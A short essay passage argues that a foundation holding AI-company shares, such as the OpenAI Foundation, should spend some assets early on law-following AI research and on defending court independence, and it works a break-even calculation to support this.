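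Spending some money early could also raise the chance of keeping the rest, for instance by funding research on law-following AI or lawyers who defend the courts' independence. Suppose a foundation with $100 billion of shares has a 10% chance of keeping a hundredfold gain. If it spends $10 billion on such work, it has $90 billion left, so it breaks even if the work raises that chance to just over 11%. Every other owner would benefit too, which gives each of them a reason to let someone else pay. A foundation that exists to benefit everyone should count those gains as its own. The OpenAI Foundation, which plans to give away about half a percent of its assets this year, could spend far more on this and still keep nearly all of its claim on a windfall.
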